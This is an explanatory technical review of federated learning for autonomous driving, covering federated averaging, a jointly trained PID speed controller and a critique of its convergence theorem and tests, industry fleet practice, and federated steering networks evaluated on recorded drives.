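# Federated learning for autonomous driving controllers: wireless connectivity at scale and its safety implications

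## Driving controllers and training across a fleet

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many devices while each device keeps its own data. Each device trains a copy of the model on the data it has recorded and sends the trained copy to a server, which combines the copies and returns the combined model to every device. Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, trace the term to Google, which first applied the method to word prediction on phone keyboards. Researchers have since applied it to cars, where the devices are vehicles on a mobile network and the model may do anything from reading traffic signs to deciding how hard to brake.

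### The driving stack

Engineers usually divide self-driving software into three stages, together called the driving stack. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a description of the surroundings, including lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and signals. The motion planner uses that description to choose a path and a target speed for the next few seconds. The controller then turns the path and speed into acceleration, braking and steering, many times a second. Poor perception can miss a cyclist, a poor planner can pick too small a gap in traffic, and a poor controller can overshoot a sensible target of 50 km/h and close on the car in front.

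A common rule for controlling speed is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Zeng, Semiari and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on the Road*, build on it in their proposal for a speed controller that many cars train together. The rule works on the error $e(t)$, which is the target speed minus the actual speed at time step $t$. In its textbook form the acceleration $u(t)$ is

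$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \sum_{k \le t} e(k)\,\Delta t + K_d\,\frac{e(t)-e(t-1)}{\Delta t}$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between steps and the three $K$ values, the gains, set the strength of each term.

The first term reacts to the present error. A car doing 18 metres per second with a target of 20 has an error of 2. With $K_p = 0.5$ the term contributes an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, so a tenth of a second later the car is doing 18.1. The second term adds up past errors, which matters on a hill: gravity can hold a car slightly below its target indefinitely, and the growing sum supplies the missing push. The third term follows the error's rate of change and eases the acceleration off as the gap closes. Zeng and colleagues use an equivalent form that corrects the previous acceleration from the latest three errors:

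$$u(t) = u(t-1) + K_p[e(t)-e(t-1)] + K_i\Delta t\,e(t) + \frac{K_d}{\Delta t}[e(t)-2e(t-1)+e(t-2)]$$

The controller's performance depends on its gains. A large $K_p$ makes the car responsive but prone to overshoot, and gains that work well on a dry, level road may work poorly on a wet slope. An engineer can fix the gains for known conditions, but Zeng and colleagues keep the PID rule and use a small neural network to choose its gains as conditions change. The cars train this network jointly.

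An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor input directly to a planned path or driving actions, which removes some of the boundaries in the stack. AI Engineer, a conference series for software developers, describes one such model, EMMA, which takes video from eight cameras and a plain-text route instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". EMMA outputs waypoints, the positions the vehicle should occupy over the next few seconds. One network therefore handles both perception and planning, but another part of the system must still steer and brake the car along the waypoints. Other end-to-end networks output the steering angle directly from a front camera image.

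### One round of federated averaging

Federated training proceeds in rounds. The server first sends the current shared model, called the global model, to the participating vehicles over the downlink (the transmission from network to vehicle). Each vehicle, or client, trains its copy on its own recordings for a number of steps, each of which adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce the error on a few samples. The vehicle then sends its new parameters back over the uplink, and the server combines the parameters it receives into the global model for the next round.

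The basic rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client $n$ holds $s_n$ training samples and finishes the round with parameters $w_n$, the new global model is

$$w = \sum_n \frac{s_n}{s_N}\, w_n, \qquad s_N = \sum_n s_n$$

so a client with twice the data has twice the influence. Because each client takes many training steps before it uploads anything, the method needs fewer exchanges over the network than one that shares every step.

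Take three cars and a model with a single parameter (the numbers here are invented). Car A, which drives mostly on motorways, has 6,000 samples and ends its local training with the value 0.50. Car B drives a mixture of roads and has 3,000 samples and the value 0.40. Car C stays in the city, with 1,000 samples and the value 0.20. The weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the server computes

$$w = 0.6 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.44$$

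A plain average would give about 0.37. The weighted result is much closer to the motorway car's value because that car recorded more data. Suppose car A enters a tunnel and its upload fails. The server averages the two models it received, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and gets 0.35. A real network has thousands or millions of parameters, and the server repeats the same calculation for each.

Because the server averages the parameters it receives, the global model depends on which vehicles manage to report in a given round, which on a mobile network is partly a matter of chance. A neural network's output is also not a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of a cautious controller and a brisk one may not produce a moderately brisk one.

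Some designs have no central server. In what Chellapandi and colleagues call decentralised federated learning, vehicles send their models directly to neighbouring vehicles, and each computes its own weighted average. This removes a single point of failure, but the vehicles must coordinate with neighbours that keep changing.

### A motorway car and a city car

Cars A and C in the example hold different kinds of data as well as different amounts. The motorway car's recordings show long stretches at high, steady speed, while the city car's show traffic lights, queues and short bursts of acceleration, so neither set represents driving as a whole. Statisticians call data independent and identically distributed (IID) when each sample is drawn independently from the same distribution. Vehicle data is usually non-IID because its distribution differs from one client to another.

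The main argument for training across a fleet is that one car's recordings cover too few situations. Zeng and colleagues point out that a car has limited onboard memory and keeps only its most recent trips, which can easily give a skewed picture. A controller trained only on motorway recordings may do well there, then meet stop-and-go traffic that its training never covered. Accidents and roadworks are a greater problem, since most cars have recorded few or none. If other cars in the fleet have met those situations, the global model can include some of what they learned.

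The differences between cars that make pooling attractive also make averaging harder. During local training, each model drifts towards what suits its own car, and it can drift further if it takes more steps before uploading. Chellapandi and colleagues note that a single global model may then serve individual vehicles poorly. Several variants of FedAvg are designed to limit the drift, including the dynamic federated proximal algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, which penalises a car's model for moving far from the global one.

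### Cars as clients, data centres as clients

A client in federated learning can be a single car or a whole data centre. In a federation of many vehicles, each client is a car with a modest computer, a small store of recent data, and an intermittent radio link. The clients are data centres when the federation consists of a few companies, or a few sites within one company, and each already holds recordings from many cars.

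NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for automated driving, runs a federation of data centres. *Federated Learning in Autonomous Vehicles Using Cross-Border Training* describes two clients and a server in Japan. With so few participants, instead of averaging, the company began with a round-robin scheme in which the server takes updates from one client at a time and passes the model on to the next. Training runs last days or weeks, and jobs hung after network outages of five to ten minutes until engineers added a way to resume them. A car that drives out of coverage halfway through an upload is a different problem, and success with two data centres is weak evidence that the approach would work with thousands of moving clients.

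The choice of client also affects privacy. Recordings stay in the car only if the car itself is the client. If the client is a data centre, they have already left the car, and federation prevents their transfer to another company or country.

### Recorded drives and closed loops

Claims about how well a federated model drives depend heavily on the kind of test used. In an open-loop test, researchers feed the model recorded driving and compare its outputs with what the human driver or the vehicle did, without letting the model control the car. If the model steers two degrees too far left at one moment, the next image still comes from the recorded, correct position, so the mistake affects only its own score. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator. The same two-degree error moves the car, so the next camera image comes from a slightly wrong position, and errors may build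 on one another until the car leaves its lane.

In the closed-loop simulation that Waymo (2026) describes, surrounding traffic reacts when the company's software swerves or brakes. In an open-loop test, which replays a recording, the car behind follows its recorded path whatever the model under test does. Open-loop tests are easy to run and suit perception reasonably well, since whether a model detects a pedestrian in a frame does not depend on what the car does next. But they leave out most of what can go wrong with a controller. Work on federated driving has begun to include harder, closed-loop tests, as in *FedE2E* (2026), a study of federated end-to-end driving.

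### The case for federating

Companies and researchers give four main reasons for training this way, and they are not equally strong.

Privacy is the concern raised most often. In AI Sweden's *Contributing to future road safety with annotations on the edge* (2022), Benny Nilsson of Zenseact, which develops driving software used in Volvo cars, notes that drivers may visit sensitive places and that the cameras film pedestrians in passing. Keeping the images in the car addresses both concerns, though model updates can still reveal something about the data used to compute them.

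There are also legal limits on moving recordings across borders, and NVIDIA cites China's Personal Information Protection Law, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar law in Korea. A company could train a separate model for each country, but each model would need its own approval. NVIDIA aims for one global model that performs at least as well as the national ones.

The third reason is the cost of sending data. By the surveys' estimates, a car produces terabytes of raw data a day, far more than anyone would send over a mobile network. A model update is much smaller. *Federated learning for trajectory prediction*, Olander and Johansson's thesis project for Volvo Cars, names transfer cost and privacy regulation as the main obstacles to learning from all the cars on the road.

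The last reason is varied experience. A federated model draws on more situations than one car can record, but so does a model that a company trains centrally on pooled data. Chellapandi and colleagues rate central training one grade above server-based federated learning, both for volume of training data and for performance on unusual or uneven data. These grades are judgements rather than measurements, and the same group mentions studies of trajectory prediction in which federated training came close to central training. Still, varied experience is a reason to prefer federation only where law, cost or lack of consent rules out pooling the data. NVIDIA expects a global model to help more with uncommon situations than with overall scores.

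Federation also requires sufficient computing power, storage and communication on every vehicle, according to *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Labels are another difficulty, because most of Zenseact's driving tasks need examples annotated, normally by trained people, who aren't available in customers' cars. This is less of a problem for controllers and end-to-end models. A speed controller can learn from its own speed error, and EMMA's training target at any moment is where the recorded vehicle went next.

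### What commercial fleets do now

According to AI Sweden's *Federated Fleet Learning*, the typical pipeline collects data from vehicles, sends it to a central hub and trains models there on supercomputers.

Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists "Fleet Learning video clips" of several megabytes each among the data it collects, and its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* states that the company collects sensor data to develop, train and validate algorithms. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's driving software, said that the company gathers clips from different cars and assembles them into a single representation of the world around the car (quoted in AIwire, 2023). Owners must first agree to share data on the vehicle's touchscreen, according to F&I and Showroom, a trade magazine for car dealers. Tesla's "fleet learning" therefore sends selected recordings out of the car. Despite its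 similar name, federated learning does nearly the opposite, keeping the recordings in the car and sending the model instead.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also learns from recorded drives. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models that generate training signals for smaller "student" models, which search driving logs for problematic situations. Waymo then uses a simulator and an automated critic to make the next improvements. In 2022, Zenseact was training on data from its own development cars, and Nilsson described the much larger number of customers' cars as a resource the company could not yet use.

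Federated training has nevertheless reached industry in a few places. NVIDIA's platform is the most mature example. When the company described it, the platform had been in production for more than a year, had about 30 data scientists using it and had released a dozen models. Most of these matched or beat models trained on data from a single location. In NVIDIA's example, a model trained only on US data could identify a road sign as a whole, while the federated model also identified the separate labels on it. The listed models include detectors for traffic lights and signs, for obstacles picked up by radar and for the state of other vehicles' doors and lamps. Another model predicts where other road users will go, and another identifies the path for the car to take. The path model comes closest to driving, but none of the listed models sets acceleration, braking or steering.

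Sweden's innovation agency, Vinnova, has funded several related projects. Zenseact, Volvo Cars and AI Sweden began work in January 2023 on training inside vehicles, and Vinnova's *Federated Fleet Learning* still listed the project as ongoing in March 2026. One expected outcome is a specification of the computing and storage that the next generation of cars would need, which suggests that the partners did not consider current hardware sufficient. According to Vinnova's *FREEPORT*, a project involving Volvo's truck business that ended in August 2025 installed data collection systems on test vehicles and customers' vehicles, then demonstrated two monitoring tasks, detecting abnormal energy use at a mine and tracking slippery roads.

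The most recent work is a 2026 study of object detection from Zenseact and RISE, Sweden's state research institute. RISE's *Cars that learn from each other to detect road hazards* lists the study's questions: how cars can use cameras to detect obstacles and other road users, how they can train a model together without sending images to a data centre, and how to carry knowledge from one generation of cars to the next. The last is a problem because FedAvg needs every client's network to have the same structure, and a new car platform may bring a different one. RISE's *DREAM* project, whose partners include Zenseact, investigates knowledge distillation as a remedy. In this method, one model learns to imitate another's outputs, so the two need not share a structure. Vinnova's *DART2*, a separate project involving RISE, Zenseact and NVIDIA's federated learning team, also includes distillation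 and runs until June 2027.

All of this Swedish car work aims to train models to perceive the vehicle's surroundings rather than control the vehicle. A better detector gives the planner a more accurate list of pedestrians, but it does not determine whether a shared controller will hold a lane on worn tyres or brake smoothly in a van carrying twice the usual load. Academic work also focuses mainly on perception. The studies listed in *A Survey of Federated Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Chellapandi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) mostly concern camera images of signs, objects, road scenes, and drowsy or distracted drivers. A few deal with steering angles, collision avoidance or, in the case of Zeng and colleagues, tracking a target speed.

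As of December 2026, no company has publicly reported a road fleet that drives with a federated controller.

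## A speed controller trained by many cars

Zeng, Semiari and colleagues presented their jointly trained speed controller at a control engineering conference in 2021, in *Federated Learning for Collaborative Controller Design of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*. They described it as the first federated framework for designing a vehicle's controller under realistic wireless conditions. The 2022 journal version, *Federated Learning on the Road*, keeps the design and the main theorem, adds a comparison with a rival controller, and proposes payments to attract the cars whose data would help most.

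### A small network that sets three gains

The controller handles speed, not steering. A small neural network adjusts the PID rule's three gains. It has two hidden layers (rows of computing units between input and output) of eight units each. If it took three inputs and produced the three gains, it would have 131 parameters, which fit in about half a kilobyte. A car could upload it very quickly, even on a poor connection.

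A practical advantage of keeping the PID rule is that an engineer can read the gains at any moment and could limit them to a chosen range, which is harder to do usefully with a network that outputs the acceleration directly. The design itself requires only that the gains not be negative.

Each car trains the network on its own speed history. Zeng and colleagues justify adaptive gains by pointing to changes in payload, road type, traffic and weather, all of which alter how a car responds to the same command. Their equations for the car's motion contain none of these. The new speed is simply the old speed plus the commanded acceleration multiplied by the sampling interval:

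$$v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)\,\Delta t$$

Under this equation every car delivers exactly the acceleration the controller commands, whether it is empty on a dry road or fully loaded on an icy hill. The cars differ only in the target speeds they have had to follow. The simulations can therefore test a controller on unfamiliar traffic, but not on an unfamiliar vehicle or road surface.

### The dynamic federated proximal algorithm

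The authors call their training method the dynamic federated proximal algorithm, or DFP. A base station acts as the server, and a round has four steps:

1. The base station broadcasts the global parameters $w_t$ to every car.
2. Each car takes 20 training steps. At each one it draws a recorded sample $\xi$ at random and adjusts its parameters $w$ to reduce
$$f_n(w,\xi)+\frac{\gamma_t}{2}\|w-w_t\|^2$$
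3. Each car transmits its new parameters on a radio channel that no other car in the group uses.
4. At the deadline, the base station averages the parameters that have arrived, with the same weights as FedAvg. The average becomes $w_{t+1}$.

The term $f_n(w,\xi)$ is the car's loss on the sample, which is higher when the controller tracks the target speed less well. The added term, the proximal penalty, grows with the squared distance between the car's parameters and those it received at the start of the round, and the coefficient $\gamma_t$ sets its strength. A motorway car can still move its controller gains towards values that suit motorways, but only if the reduction in loss outweighs the increase in the penalty.

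In each training step, the car computes the gradient $\nabla f_n$, the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the opposite way. With a step size of $\eta$, the whole step is

$$w \leftarrow w-\eta\,\big[\nabla f_n(w,\xi)+\gamma_t\,(w-w_t)\big]$$

The penalty has no effect on the first step, when the car still holds the global parameters, and its effect grows as the car's parameters move further from them.

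How much the penalty limits a car's drift depends on the settings, and at those in the conference paper DFP is very nearly FedAvg. Zeng and colleagues use a step size of 0.01 and a coefficient of 0.1, so each step removes one thousandth of the drift accumulated so far. If the gradient stayed constant throughout the round, 20 steps without the penalty would move the parameters 20 units, where one unit is the length of an unpenalised step. With the penalty, they would move 19.8 units, about 1% less.

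The base station discards late work, and a car's chance of meeting the deadline depends partly on its distance from the mast, radio interference and its computing speed. Some cars will therefore report more often than others throughout training. *Empowering Federated Learning with Implicit Gossiping* (2024) shows the effect on FedAvg using two clients whose ideal parameter values are 0 and 100. If both connect half the time, training settles on average at the fair compromise of 50. If one connects more often, the result shifts towards its value, possibly by a long way. *Federated Learning under Heterogeneous and Correlated Client Availability* (2023) proves more generally that uneven availability leads training to the optimum of a biased objective, in which some clients count for more than they should. DFP's penalty does not correct this, because it pulls each car towards a global model that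 already has the bias.

### FedProx, the source of the penalty

The penalty comes from FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues designed for phones, sensors and other devices that differ in their data and computing power (*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, 2018). The formula is the same, but they call the coefficient $\mu$ and Zeng's group calls it $\gamma$.

FedProx also uses partial work from slow devices. A device that has completed only 7 of the 20 requested passes through its data sends the parameters it has reached, and the server includes them in the average. Under FedAvg, the server commonly drops such a device. DFP adopts FedProx's penalty but does not accept partial work. Accepting it would help a car with a slow or busy computer, but not one whose upload fails.

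Li and colleagues tested FedProx on synthetic data and four real datasets: handwritten digits, handwritten characters, tweets and the plays of Shakespeare. They deliberately made the data differ between devices. Each of the 1,000 devices in the digit test held examples of only two digits, and each speaking role in the plays became a separate device. The server selected ten devices per round, and the researchers forced none, half or 90% of them to stop early.

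When 90% of devices stopped early, FedProx's test accuracy was on average 22 percentage points higher than FedAvg's. That gain combines the effects of keeping partial work and adding the penalty. Keeping partial work without the penalty made training faster and more stable, and adding the penalty then kept some runs from diverging. Only the penalty's share of the improvement applies to DFP. On synthetic data with the same distribution on every device, dropping the slow devices did little harm, and the penalty could slow training.

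The coefficient also needs tuning. A large one keeps each device's model close to its starting point, while a small one may make no difference. Li's group tried 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on five datasets, and the best value was 1 for three of them, 0.01 for another and 0.001 for the last. They also tried adjusting the coefficient during training, raising it by 0.1 when the loss rose and lowering it by 0.1 after five successive falls, which worked well on two synthetic datasets. Because FedProx's behaviour depends on the coefficient, a comparison with it means little unless the researchers report the value they used.

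Recent results suggest that the penalty can help but does not do so reliably. In *Med-MMFL* (2026), a benchmark of six federated algorithms on medical data, FedProx came first in 7 of 16 settings, did especially well on non-IID data, and shared the top ranks with plain FedAvg. *Distributed Learning with Selective State Space Models* (2026) gives theoretical bounds for a family of neural networks that process sequences. These bounds show a trade-off and do not imply that every positive penalty coefficient improves the convergence guarantee.

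### What the convergence theorem covers

Zeng's group make a stronger theoretical claim for DFP, based on a theorem about how much one round lowers the global loss $f$, the average loss over all the fleet's samples.

The theorem assumes that each car's gradient changes smoothly: if the parameters move by some distance, the gradient changes by at most $L$ times that distance. It also assumes a limit on noise. A gradient computed from one random sample differs from the gradient over all the car's data, and the square of this difference must average no more than $\sigma^2$. Both assumptions are standard in optimisation theory. Write $I$ for the number of local steps, $s_n$ for car $n$'s number of samples, $s_N$ for the fleet's total, and $p_n$ for the participation probability, the chance that car $n$ reports in time. The bound is then

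$$\mathbb{E}[f(w_{t+1})]\le f(w_t)-\underbrace{\frac{\eta(1+\gamma)I}{2s_N}\cdot\frac{\sum_n p_n s_n^2\|\nabla f_n(w_t)\|^2}{\sum_n p_n s_n}}_{\text{progress}}+\underbrace{C\sigma^2\cdot\frac{\sum_n p_n s_n^2}{\sum_n p_n s_n}}_{\text{noise}}$$

$$C=L\eta^2I+\frac{L\eta^3I^2}{2s_N}+\frac{\eta\gamma\,\big[I+I^2(1+\eta)^2\big]}{2s_N}$$

The progress term is large when the cars' losses are steep, meaning there is still much to learn. Cars with more data and better connections have more weight in it. The noise term reflects the error introduced by learning from one random sample at a time. The first two parts of $C$ also apply to FedAvg. The last part comes from the penalty, which depends on a displacement that is itself partly noise.

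Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives the bound for FedAvg, so the two methods are easy to compare. The penalty multiplies progress by $1+\gamma$ and also adds noise. In the conference paper, Zeng and colleagues state that DFP has the smaller bound whenever two conditions on the settings hold, and in the journal version they require only one of the conditions. The algebra supports neither statement. Subtracting one bound from the other shows that DFP's is smaller only if

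$$\frac{\sum_n p_n s_n^2\|\nabla f_n(w_t)\|^2}{\sum_n p_n s_n^2} > \big[1+I(1+\eta)^2\big]\,\sigma^2$$

The left side is a weighted average of the cars' squared gradients. With 20 local steps and a step size of 0.01, it must exceed the noise limit $\sigma^2$ by a factor of about 21. This may hold early in training, when gradients are large, but it becomes less likely as the cars approach a good solution and their gradients shrink. If the inequality fails, FedAvg has the better bound. The coefficient $\gamma$ cancels out of the comparison, so tuning it cannot change which bound is better. The paper's two conditions involve neither the gradients nor $\sigma^2$, so they cannot guarantee the inequality.

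The simulations also fall outside the theorem. One of its conditions is

$$L^2\eta^2I^2+\gamma I^2(1+\eta)^2+2s_NL\eta I\le 1$$

At the conference paper's settings, the middle term alone equals 40.8. Bringing it below 1 would require cutting the coefficient from 0.1 to less than 0.0025, or the number of local steps from 20 to 3. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, training may still converge, though the theorem does not guarantee it.

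A further difficulty is that the bound can fail on non-IID data, which DFP is meant to handle. In a simple example, two cars have one sample each and share a single parameter $w$. Their losses are $w^2/2$ and $(w-1)^2/2$, so the best shared value is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.125. If both cars report and each takes one local step of size 0.2 from that value, with $\gamma=0.1$, one moves to 0.4 and the other to 0.6. The average stays at 0.5 and the loss at 0.125. These settings satisfy both conditions, and the noise is zero. Yet under the bound, the new loss should be at most 0.111, which no shared value can achieve.

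The error arises because the progress term uses each car's own gradient. At a good compromise, these gradients can be large and cancel out, but they still count as progress in the bound. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis of FedProx by assuming a limit on how far local gradients can exceed the global one. They note that even with this assumption, their theory does not show that FedProx outperforms ordinary distributed training, in which devices share every step.

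Zeng's group derive a measure of each car's data quality from the same bound. The measure is positive if the car's expected progress exceeds its noise and negative otherwise. A car that has recorded something new to the global model, such as an emergency stop, tends to have a large gradient and a high score. A car with a faulty speed sensor could score highly for the same reason. The measure also falls as training succeeds, because gradients shrink while the noise limit stays the same.

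### Tracking recorded speeds

Because of the theorem's weaknesses, the case for the controller rests on simulation. Zeng and colleagues used two sets of real driving data. The Berkeley DeepDrive (BDD) data is a large collection of annotated driving videos from across the United States. The dataset of annotated car trajectories (DACT) holds trips of more than ten minutes each from Columbus, Ohio, divided into labelled segments such as speeding up and slowing down. The simulation placed 20 lanes at random around the centre of a 2 km by 2 km square and assigned cars to the lanes at random.

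The tracking tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The controller's errors affect its next decision, because the car's speed depends on its earlier accelerations. But the target speed comes from a recording, so it does not change if the car gets too close to the one in front.

The first comparison tested DFP against a controller trained only on one car's smooth slow-downs. It used three DACT scenarios: harsh braking at an accident, stop-and-go traffic in a jam, and changing speed limits in roadworks. DFP followed the target speed closely in all three. During the harsh stop, DFP braked steadily, while the local controller alternated between braking and accelerating. In the other two scenarios, the local controller changed speed more abruptly than the target. In another test, a local controller trained on smooth speed-ups was at one point 1.42 metres per second off target. The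 paper cites 0.5 metres per second as a common design limit.

They also compared the distance each car had travelled by the end of a trip with the distance it should have covered. For the local controller, 90% of the errors were below 80 m, and for DFP, 90% were below about 40 m. About 80% of DFP's errors were below 20 m with 10 MHz per radio channel, compared with about 68% with 1 MHz, because more cars met the deadline on the wider channel.

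These results show that a controller trained on varied driving copes better with varied driving. They show less about federated learning, because the local controller had been trained on only one kind of manoeuvre. A real car meets jams, junctions and open roads within a few days, and a local controller trained on that experience would be a stronger baseline. The conference paper also doesn't include a controller trained centrally on the pooled data, so it can't show how much performance is lost by using federated training instead.

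The conference paper also omits what would be the most informative comparison, a PID controller with fixed gains. In the paper's model of the car, with one decision per second, an engineer could set $K_p$ to 1 and the other two gains to 0. The commanded acceleration would then equal the speed error, and if nothing limited the acceleration, the car would reach each target speed exactly one second later. It would do this in a jam, at roadworks or behind an accident, with no training. Adaptive gains are useful when the vehicle or the road changes, but the simulation doesn't include those changes.

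### Against model predictive control

The journal version adds a comparison with a stronger controller, model predictive control. It uses a model of the car to predict the effect of several future accelerations, chooses the best sequence, applies the first one, and plans again. The mean squared speed errors in three traffic scenarios were as follows.

| Scenario | DFP | Model predictive control | Ratio |
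|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0993 | 0.4231 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 0.0114 | 0.2751 | 24 |
| 3 | 0.0032 | 0.0561 | 18 |

The gap is large, but the predictive controller sampled the speed every two seconds and DFP every second. Suppose the target speed falls steadily and a simple controller corrects its whole error at each decision. If it acts every two seconds instead of every second, it trails the target by twice as much, and its squared error is four times as large. Sampling could therefore account for nearly all of the difference in scenario 1. However, this calculation leaves most of the gap in the other two scenarios unexplained, and a predictive controller that knows the target in advance need not lag in this way. Still, a comparison at equal rates would have been easy to make, and without it the size of DFP's advantage is unknown.

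Both rates are also slow for a vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres between decisions one second apart.

None of the tests measured collisions or the gap to the car in front, and neither speed error nor distance error can replace those measurements. An average speed error of 0.07 metres per second adds up to about 40 m over a ten-minute trip, but in traffic the planner would detect the changing gap and adjust the target. Dangerous errors can also occur briefly even when the average is low. If a car travels 1.42 metres per second too fast for one second while the traffic ahead is braking, it loses 1.4 m of its safety margin, and the danger depends on how large that margin was.

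### DFP against FedAvg and FedProx

The training comparison used the BDD data. DFP's loss settled close to zero after about 20 rounds. After 100 rounds, FedAvg's loss was still about 0.62 and FedProx's about 0.38. Taken at face value, this gap is the strongest evidence for DFP, but the published settings do not explain it.

A penalty that shortens a car's drift by about 1% per round should produce a training curve very close to FedAvg's if the step size and number of local steps are the same. The FedProx result is just as puzzling, because FedProx uses the same penalty and differs mainly in keeping partial work, which should help. The conference paper gives no step size, number of local steps or penalty coefficient for either baseline. Different values could produce gaps of this size, and so could a different choice of cars in each round. Without those details, the comparison is weak evidence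 that DFP's design is responsible for the gaps.

It is also unclear whether the cars' training data was non-IID. Zeng and colleagues say they chose BDD to test the algorithms on unbalanced, non-IID data, but they also say they split the training data among the cars at random. If they assigned individual samples, every car would have received a similar mixture, and the data would have been close to IID. Assigning whole trips would have preserved more of the differences. The FedProx experiments in which each device held images of only two digits are a clearer test, because the differences between clients are easy to see.

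### What "adapting to traffic" can mean

The paper concludes that DFP lets a car adapt quickly to changing traffic, and it puts the time for 20 rounds at 0.2 seconds. The journal version says each round takes 0.02 seconds, so 20 rounds would take 0.4 seconds. Both figures are shorter than the one-second interval between control decisions, so the whole fleet could start and finish training before any car recorded another speed sample.

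Training at that pace cannot be a response to current road conditions, because the cars have no new data from the road. The figure measures how fast the cars can process recordings they already hold, and it depends on a very small workload. With the conference paper's processor, which runs a billion cycles per second and needs 1,000 cycles to process each bit, 20 local steps fit into 0.02 seconds only if each step uses at most 1,000 bits, and that leaves no time for the upload. A thousand bits holds about thirty 32-bit numbers, while a single camera image is thousands of times larger.

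A car with this controller adapts within seconds without a radio link. The PID rule reacts to each new speed error, and the network can change the gains using what it has already learned. Retraining is slower, and its pace depends on how quickly cars collect new driving data. At one sample per second, a ten-minute trip through a jam yields 600 samples. A car entering its first jam benefits if other cars have already driven through one, trained on the recording and uploaded the result, perhaps the day before.

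*Combining Federated Learning and Control* (Weber, Gurtner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. Distributed control, in which several linked controllers manage a physical system together, has to work in real time, while federated learning improves models gradually and has no real-time requirements. On that view, the main benefit of DFP would be that a car enters unfamiliar traffic with a better-prepared controller. Convergence in a fraction of a second adds little to that, and a fleet that replaced its gain-setting network several times between control decisions would have no opportunity to test each version.

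### Later work

Later researchers have cited the speed controller more than they have developed it further. Weber and colleagues list it among existing work on federated controller design. *Function-Space ADMM for Decentralized Federated Learning* (May 2026) cites it as its example of federated learning applied to automotive control. The paper also cites several studies that do the reverse, using PID rules to improve federated training. Zeng's dissertation, *Joint Communication, Control, and Learning for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), covers the wider problem of designing all three together for ground and air vehicles.

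The later paper *Enhancing Vehicular Platooning with Wireless Federated Learning* (2025) concerns platoons, in which vehicles follow one another closely under automatic control. Its method selects which vehicles should train and allocates resources to them, and it improved the freshness of the information by up to 45% over the alternatives. However, the experiments involved classifying terrain in AI4MARS, a set of images from Mars rovers, so they do not show whether a platoon would keep its spacing.

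Control theorists have made more progress on guarantees. *Model-free Learning with Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2023) applies federated learning to the linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that balances tracking error against control effort. If the systems are similar enough and the step sizes are suitable, every version of the shared controller, including those produced during training, keeps every system stable. DFP's theorem concerns only the average loss, not stability. However, the 2023 guarantee applies to linear systems, not to a PID rule whose gains a neural network keeps changing.

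Weber and colleagues also describe FLEET-MERGE, a method for combining neural-network controllers from many robots. Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in different orders, and averaging them parameter by parameter then mixes unrelated units. FLEET-MERGE accounts for the different orders before merging. This is less of a problem for DFP because all its cars start each round from the same parameters, but it would return if a manufacturer merged networks that different fleets had trained separately.

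The survey's clearest hardware example used three laboratory pendulums rather than cars. By training jointly, the pendulums learned to swing themselves upright much sooner than they would have alone, despite slight differences in how they moved. Zeng and colleagues named steering and model predictive control as the next applications of DFP to study.

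## Steering and driving from camera images

Steering from a camera takes a much larger network than setting the speed controller's three gains. The network has to find the lane in an image of thousands of pixels, and most steering networks trained with federated learning have tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters. The network learns to predict the steering angle the driver chose when the camera recorded each image, an approach called imitation learning.

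The usual measure of a steering network is its root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and recorded steering angles. Because the differences are squared, a few large mistakes can raise the RMSE considerably. Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 tested different ways of federating a steering network. All three reported RMSE on recorded drives, so their tests were open-loop.

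### Averaging without waiting for slow cars

A server can wait for its slowest client or, as in DFP, discard late work. Zhang, Bosch and Olsson (2021), in *Real-time End-to-End Federated Learning*, kept late work but gave it less weight. Their server numbers each version of the global model and updates it whenever a car uploads. If the current version is $v$ and car $k$ trained from version $v_k$, the server computes

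$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w+\alpha\,w_k,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{v-v_k+1}$$

A car supplies a third of the new model if it is two versions behind, and a seventh if it is six behind. A car less than two versions behind keeps training instead of uploading, which stops cars with fast computers from dominating. A car more than six versions behind discards its local training and fetches the newest model, so a car that is always slow may never contribute.

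The group simulated four cars on four computers, using 40,000 images from a 6 km route in Los Angeles. Two cars received images of motorway and city driving, one received hills, and one received a mixture of hills and city. Each trained on the first 70% of its images and predicted steering angles for the rest. The group's method had an overall error of 11.3 degrees, compared with 12.8 for FedAvg, 13.2 for central training on the pooled images and 17.0 for cars that trained alone. Training took 11 minutes, compared with 100 for FedAvg, because one car had no graphics processor and under FedAvg the other three cars had to wait for it.

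Federated learning's advantage over training each car's model alone is plausible, since the cars had seen different kinds of road. Its advantage over central training is harder to explain, because the central model learned from the same images without delay or averaging. All the images came from one short route, so the methods could rank differently elsewhere. Even the best method was off by 18.6 degrees on the test images from the hills.

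### FADNet, trained without a server

In *Deep Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2021) removed the server. Each participant, which they call a silo, averages the parameters it receives with its own, takes a training step and sends the result to a few neighbours. They chose the links between silos to keep the rounds short. For testing, they averaged the parameters of all the silos. They suggest that a silo could be a car, but they based their two layouts, with 11 and 22 silos, on networks of data centres and gave every silo its own graphics processor.

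They also designed a network, FADNet, to tolerate averaging. It normalises the input images to reduce differences between silos. It also adds pooling layers, which summarise features across the image and have no parameters, so differences between silos' parameters cannot affect them directly. The network has 317,729 parameters.

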